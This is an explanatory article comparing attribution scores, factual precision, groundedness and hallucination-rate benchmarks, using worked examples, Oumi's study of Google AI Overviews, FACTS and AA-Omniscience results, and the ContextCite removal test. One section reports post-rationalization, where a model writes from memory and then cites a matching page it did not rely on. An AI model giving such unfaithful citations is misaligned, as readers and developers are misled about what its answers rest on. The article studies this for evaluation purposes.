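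Testing the judge before training is necessary but not enough, because the answers change as the model learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A developer who relies on a support reward therefore needs people to label the model's latest answers during training.

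## What attribution and factual precision say about each other

Attribution scores and factual precision are two versions of one calculation. Each takes the claims in an answer, checks every claim against some evidence and reports the share that pass. If A is the list of claims and E(a) is the evidence used for claim a, then:

score = (number of claims a in A that E(a) supports) / (number of claims in A)

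FActScore checks every claim against the same knowledge source C, so E(a) = C. Min and colleagues deliberately defined the score relative to a source that users trust rather than a single global standard of truth, and the formula works with any source. Replacing C with the passages cited for each claim turns FActScore into an attribution score, while replacing it with everything the system retrieved gives a measure of groundedness.

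When measuring factual precision, the evaluator chooses the knowledge source C. When measuring attribution, the system being tested chooses its own citations, so it can raise its score by finding pages that support its answers.

FActScore can check every claim against its knowledge source C, whether or not the claim has a citation. Under an attribution score, an uncited claim has no evidence to be checked against, so the evaluator must either count the claim as unsupported or leave it out. Attribution scores also usually count sentences, while FActScore counts atomic facts.

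Using atomic facts throughout, and failing uncited claims, the Veldon Bridge answer scores as follows:

| Atomic fact | Encyclopedia | Passages cited for it | All retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ada Renn designed the bridge. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge is 400 metres long. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge has been listed since 1988. | Yes | No | No |
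| The bridge replaced a ferry. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bridge closed in 2004. | No | No | No |
| Score | 4/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |

Factual precision and groundedness are both 4/6, but they differ on two facts. The encyclopedia contradicts the stated length and confirms the listing, while the retrieved passages support the length and don't mention the listing. The attribution score is lower than groundedness only because the sentence about the ferry has no citation. Leaving that sentence out would raise the attribution score to 3/5, and scoring whole sentences would lower it to 2/5.

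### What two averages can establish

Equal scores can hide disagreements because an average doesn't show which claims passed. Suppose an answer has an attribution score of s and a factual precision of f, both calculated over the same claims. The share of claims that pass both tests must lie within these limits:

at least s + f − 1 (or 0, if that is negative)

at most the smaller of s and f

If attribution and factual precision are both 95%, at least 90% of the claims are both attributed and true by the evaluator's standard. For the Veldon Bridge, the scores are 3/6 and 4/6, so the share of claims that are both could be anywhere from 1/6 to 3/6. It is 2/6, because only the claims about the opening date and the designer are both attributed and true.

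In general, neither score limits the other. An answer that copies only false statements from a website and cites it can have perfect attribution and a factual precision of zero. An accurate answer with no citations has perfect factual precision and an attribution score of zero.

Factual precision can't be lower than the attribution score, however, if a system cites only Wikipedia, the evaluator uses all of Wikipedia as the knowledge source, and Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself. Any claim supported by its citation is then supported by the knowledge source too. In practice, factual precision can still come out lower if the scorer makes errors or searches only part of Wikipedia, as FActScore's does.

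### "Well attributed, therefore true"

A well-attributed claim can still be false, because the source may be inaccurate or out of date, the passage may mean something different in context, or the scorer may have misjudged whether the passage supports the claim.

An answer can match its source and still be false, most obviously when someone made up what the source says. A New York Times article, republished in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes an experiment by Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast co-host. He published a blog post claiming he had beaten nine other contestants at a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, which was fictional. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and mentioned his victory. A scorer that compared this answer with his post would pass it. Google replied that its protections block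 the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples involve unrealistic searches.

An accurate source can also become out of date. When the wrestler Hulk Hogan died, earlier articles that described him as alive became bad sources for his current status. The Miami Herald article describes a user who asked when Hogan had died and was told that there were no credible reports of his death, although a *Daily Mail* headline about it appeared just below the answer. If an answer had cited an old profile of Hogan to say that he was alive, a scorer that ignored the profile's date would have marked the statement as supported.

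When a cited page contains conflicting statements, the score can depend on how much of the page the scorer receives. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. One of the three pages it cited was a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A scorer given only the sentence with 1987 would pass the claim, while one given the whole article should detect the conflict. The other two citations, a Facebook page and a travel blog, didn't settle the date.

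Ding and colleagues found that the scorer's reliability depends on the material, so a passing result is stronger evidence in some collections than in others.

Even when all four assumptions usually hold, support may reveal little about which claims are true. Suppose 90% of the claims that a scorer passes really have support, as do 30% of those it rejects. Suppose also that 95% of supported claims are true. How much a passing verdict matters then depends on how often the model is right without support:

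| Unsupported claims that are true | Passed claims that are true | Rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| 85% | 94.0% | 88.0% |

In the first row, for example, 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895. A passing verdict makes a large difference when a model's unsupported claims are often wrong, but a difference of only 6 points when the model already gets most facts right. As models get more facts right, attribution scores may become worse at separating true claims from false ones, even if sources and scorers stay equally good. This could partly explain why the audit of health overviews found no correlation between support and medical accuracy.

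### "True, therefore well attributed"

A true claim counts as attributed only if the answer cites a source for it and the cited passage supports all of it. In the Veldon Bridge answer, the sentence about the ferry is true but has no citation, and the sentence about the listing is true but not fully supported by the passage it cites.

True claims with poor citations are common because a model can state a fact it learned in training without having found a page that supports it. The unsupported sentences in the 2023 audit of search engines were therefore not necessarily false. Scorer errors also increase the difference between attribution and factual precision scores, as when AutoAIS rejected well-supported claims in ExpertQA.

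The presence of a citation is an even weaker sign of factual accuracy. When Min and colleagues examined PerplexityAI's biographies in 2023, 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported had citations, compared with 37.6% of those it didn't support. This comparison didn't test whether the cited pages supported the sentences, so it isn't evidence about attribution scores.

A link to an accurate page doesn't guarantee a true answer either. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's website, which lists him as an inductee, but answered that there was no record of his induction. Both kinds of metric should catch this error, provided that the scorer checks the answer against the page instead of just rewarding a link to a reputable site.

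### The value of being able to check

Defenders of attribution can reply that its purpose is to let a reader check a claim, not to prove it true. A reader can open the cited document even when an evaluator has no trusted source to use as C and so can't run FActScore. This is the case for an event that happened an hour ago, a company's private contracts or a question on which experts disagree.

This is why Manos Koukoumidis, chief executive of the AI company Oumi, objects to answers that are correct but poorly cited. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" he asked in the Miami Herald article.

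Few readers check cited sources, as Pew's browsing data showed. Citations may do harm if readers treat them as a substitute for checking. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers more when the answers contained citations.

How useful citations are depends on who is using the system. A lawyer, an editor or a fact-checker may have to open the sources anyway, so good citations save them time. Citations can also help people who never open the sources, if someone else does and reports an error. But for someone who wants a quick answer about a drug dose, being able to check the answer helps little unless they do check it, and whether the answer is true matters far more.

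### Systems with both kinds of score

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi, at the request of the New York Times, measured correctness and support on the same AI Overviews. The company searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly. HallOumi++, an unreleased successor to the HallOumi checker, judged whether the cited text supported each claim.

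For overviews written by Gemini 3 in early 2026, the results were:

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

More than half of the correct overviews therefore contained an unsupported claim. But an overview counted as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it contained, and as fully supported only if its sources supported every claim. Overviews averaged about three claims. An overview could give the right date, add a true background detail that its sources didn't mention, and count as correct but not fully supported.

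The results for single claims look less alarming, since the cited text supported 67% of the 4,876 claims. They also suggest that support and correctness were related, because about 68% of claims in correct overviews had support, compared with roughly half in incorrect ones. The second figure is approximate because Webb published rounded percentages and few overviews were incorrect. This pattern still contrasts with the health audit, perhaps because SimpleQA asks for single facts that a source either contains or doesn't, while the health rubrics also penalized missing advice.

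#### More accurate, less supported

Oumi also compared overviews written by Gemini 2 in late 2025 with those written by Gemini 3 for the same 158 questions.

| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Correctness rose by 5 points while the share of correct and fully supported overviews fell by 14. A developer who tracked only one figure would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. The gain in correctness amounts to about eight questions and could easily be chance, but the fall in support covers about 22 and is harder to dismiss as chance. Webb speculates that models trained to reason at length may make more unsupported claims. Another possibility is that Gemini 3 added more detail, since an overview with more claims is more likely to contain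 an unsupported one.

The Miami Herald article gives 37% and 56% as the shares of *correct* answers that were ungrounded, but Webb's chart shows that they are shares of all 158 overviews. Among correct overviews only, the figures would be about 42% and 60%, so the article slightly understates the problem.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. On the first point, Webb notes that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on a version whose answers Google has verified. The second point seems fair, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult.

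The exact support rate is also open to doubt. Oumi kept only overviews whose citations all pointed to specific fragments of web pages, and it gave the judge only those fragments. A claim would fail if its evidence was elsewhere on the page, where a reader might have found it. This filter may be one reason more than 60% of the 4,326 searches were lost, and the remaining overviews may not be typical. People checked the judge on only 25 accurate overviews, where it wrongly accepted no claims and wrongly rejected about 3%.

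#### Google's FACTS benchmarks

Google DeepMind and other Google teams test groundedness and factual knowledge separately. As Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, explain, the suite has four parts, one of which concerns images. The other three are:

- Grounding: the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and must answer, summarize or rewrite using only that document. An automatic judge decides whether the response is grounded in it.
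- Parametric: the model answers 2,104 short questions from memory. All the answers are in Wikipedia, but five open models failed every question.
- Search: the model answers 1,884 questions with the help of a search engine, which is the same for all models.

None of these is an attribution score, because none checks whether a citation supports its claim. But Grounding and Parametric separate the two abilities that good attribution and factual precision draw on, namely keeping to a source and knowing facts. A selection of the 15 models shows how far they can diverge:

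| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 | 29.0 | 74.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are equally good at keeping to a document, but Gemini 3 Pro answers more than twice as many questions from memory. Claude and o3 have nearly identical search scores despite their opposite strengths, possibly because search scores depend on both abilities and a model can make up for weakness in one with strength in the other.

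Across all 15 models, the correlation between the Grounding and Parametric scores is about 0.33. Some of the divergence reflects how often models decline to answer rather than what they know. Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined to answer 31% of the Parametric questions, while o3 declined only 2%. Counting only the questions each model attempted, as FActScore does, narrows o3's lead over Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 28 points to 16 and raises the correlation across models to about 0.45. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance.

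These models date from 2025 and have since been replaced, so the scores don't show how current products perform. Gemini models also graded the Parametric and Search answers, which might favor Google's own systems. However, Cheng and colleagues compared their Parametric judge with a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI and found the same rankings.

### Why hallucination rates don't match

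A model can have a hallucination rate of 4%, 33% or 81% depending on which of these properties a benchmark measures and what it divides by. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, produces some of the most widely quoted rates. According to Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, models answer difficult questions with short answers, such as names or dates, without documents or search tools. The prompt instructs them to decline if they aren't confident. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the rate is:

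hallucination rate = incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported these results in October 2026. The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly.

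| Model | Hallucination rate | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

Claude was wrong on about one question in six, although its 50% hallucination rate could be misread as meaning that half of its answers are false. It also answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model. (The figures for Claude's answers are derived from its overall score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.) Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than Argon, even though it answers more questions correctly, because it attempts more of the questions it can't answer.

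Grounding benchmarks can rank models in the opposite order from benchmarks that test answers from memory. In the original 2025 results for AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but GPT-5 had a higher hallucination rate (81% against 64%). On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 (69.6 against 54.7). These results are compatible because a model may guess too readily from memory and still keep closely to a document it has been given.

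The figures also have different units:

| Measure | What counts as a failure | What the failures are divided by |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | An answer that conflicts with the reference answer | Questions not answered correctly, including refusals |
| FACTS Grounding, share failed | A response that isn't grounded in the supplied document | Responses |
| Oumi's hallucination rate | A claim that the cited text doesn't support | Claims |
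| 100% minus FActScore | An atomic fact that Wikipedia doesn't support | Atomic facts, averaged over answered prompts |

About 33% of the claims in AI Overviews failed Oumi's check, although 91% of the overviews answered their question correctly. Oumi's failure rate would rise only if a larger share of claims failed, whereas a failure rate on FACTS Grounding would also rise if responses became longer, because each response would have more chances to contain a mistake.

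Even rates from one benchmark may not be comparable over time. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed saturated and public questions from AA-Omniscience, revised ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. GPT-5's rate was 81% on the old version and GPT-6 Astra's was 50% on the new one, but the changes to the questions may account for some of the difference.

### Whether the model used its source

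Neither an attribution score nor factual precision measures whether a cited passage influenced the answer. A model might generate the sentence "The Veldon Bridge opened in 1931" from its training data, then cite passage 1 because it contains the same date. The claim is true and the citation supports it, so it passes both tests, but the model would have written the same sentence without the passage.

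Agnoli and colleagues suggest this could be happening in AI Overviews. Overviews without citations scored about as well on physicians' criteria as those with them, which would make sense if Gemini wrote mostly from memory and found matching pages afterwards. They also offer other explanations, such as online sources that are out of date or don't reflect medical consensus. To tell these explanations apart, they would have needed to compare Gemini's advice with and without search, but they didn't have that comparison.

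Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this habit post-rationalization. They distinguish a correct citation, which supports its statement, from a faithful one, which reflects a document the model relied on. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. That is the highest rate they found, not an average for all systems.

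#### Removing a passage

The most direct test of whether a model relied on a passage is to remove the passage and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model gives "1931" a probability of 98% with passage 1. If the probability drops to 2% without the passage, the model relied on it. If it drops only to 95%, the model hardly needed it.

Removing one passage at a time can give the wrong result when two passages contain the same fact. If passage 1 and a local history page both give the opening date, the model can use either, so removing just one changes little and both appear irrelevant. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this problem by removing many random combinations:

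1. Divide the material that the model received into parts, such as sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of the parts and calculate how likely the model would be to write its original statement from the rest.
3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a simple equation that predicts the likelihood from which parts were present.

The equation has the form:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

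Here p is the probability of the original statement, and vᵢ is 1 if part i was present and 0 if it was removed. The weight wᵢ estimates how much part i contributed. The fitting procedure favors weights of zero, on the assumption that most parts don't matter to any one statement. Some selections will remove both pages with the opening date, so both can receive a positive weight. But a sum of separate weights is only an approximation when either page alone would have been enough.

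A source can influence an answer without supporting it. A model could rely heavily on the Hall of Fame's website and still misreport what it contains. Removing the page would then change the answer, but the citation would still fail a check for support. The test is also impractical for outsiders, who can't remove a page from Google's results or see the probabilities that Gemini assigns. Repeating the search doesn't solve this, because Google can give different answers to the same query seconds apart.

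Whether the model used the source makes no difference to a reader who wants to verify one claim, but it matters to a developer who expects answers to change when the documents do. If a hospital updates its dosing guidelines, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old dose. This problem would not show up in its scores before the update, because its memory still matched the guidelines.

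### Choosing a measure

An evaluator should first identify the decision that the score will inform. Several of the questions below need a measure other than an attribution score or factual precision.

| Practical question | Measure to use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Can readers confirm the answer's claims from its citations? | Citation recall, checked against the full cited pages | Whether the pages are right |
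| Will readers waste time on useless citations? | Citation precision | Claims with no citation |
| Did the system keep to the documents it received? | Groundedness | Missing citations and errors in the documents |
| How much of what the answer states is true? | Factual precision, with a knowledge source suited to the subject | Omissions, and true facts that the source lacks |
| Does the answer include what the user needs? | A list of required facts written for the question | Errors in anything not on the list |
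| Does the model decline when it doesn't know? | AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, reported with accuracy | How the model behaves with documents or search |
| Are the cited sources reliable and current? | A separate assessment of source quality | Whether the answer reports them correctly |
| Did the model rely on the sources it cites? | A removal test such as ContextCite | Whether the sources support the claims |
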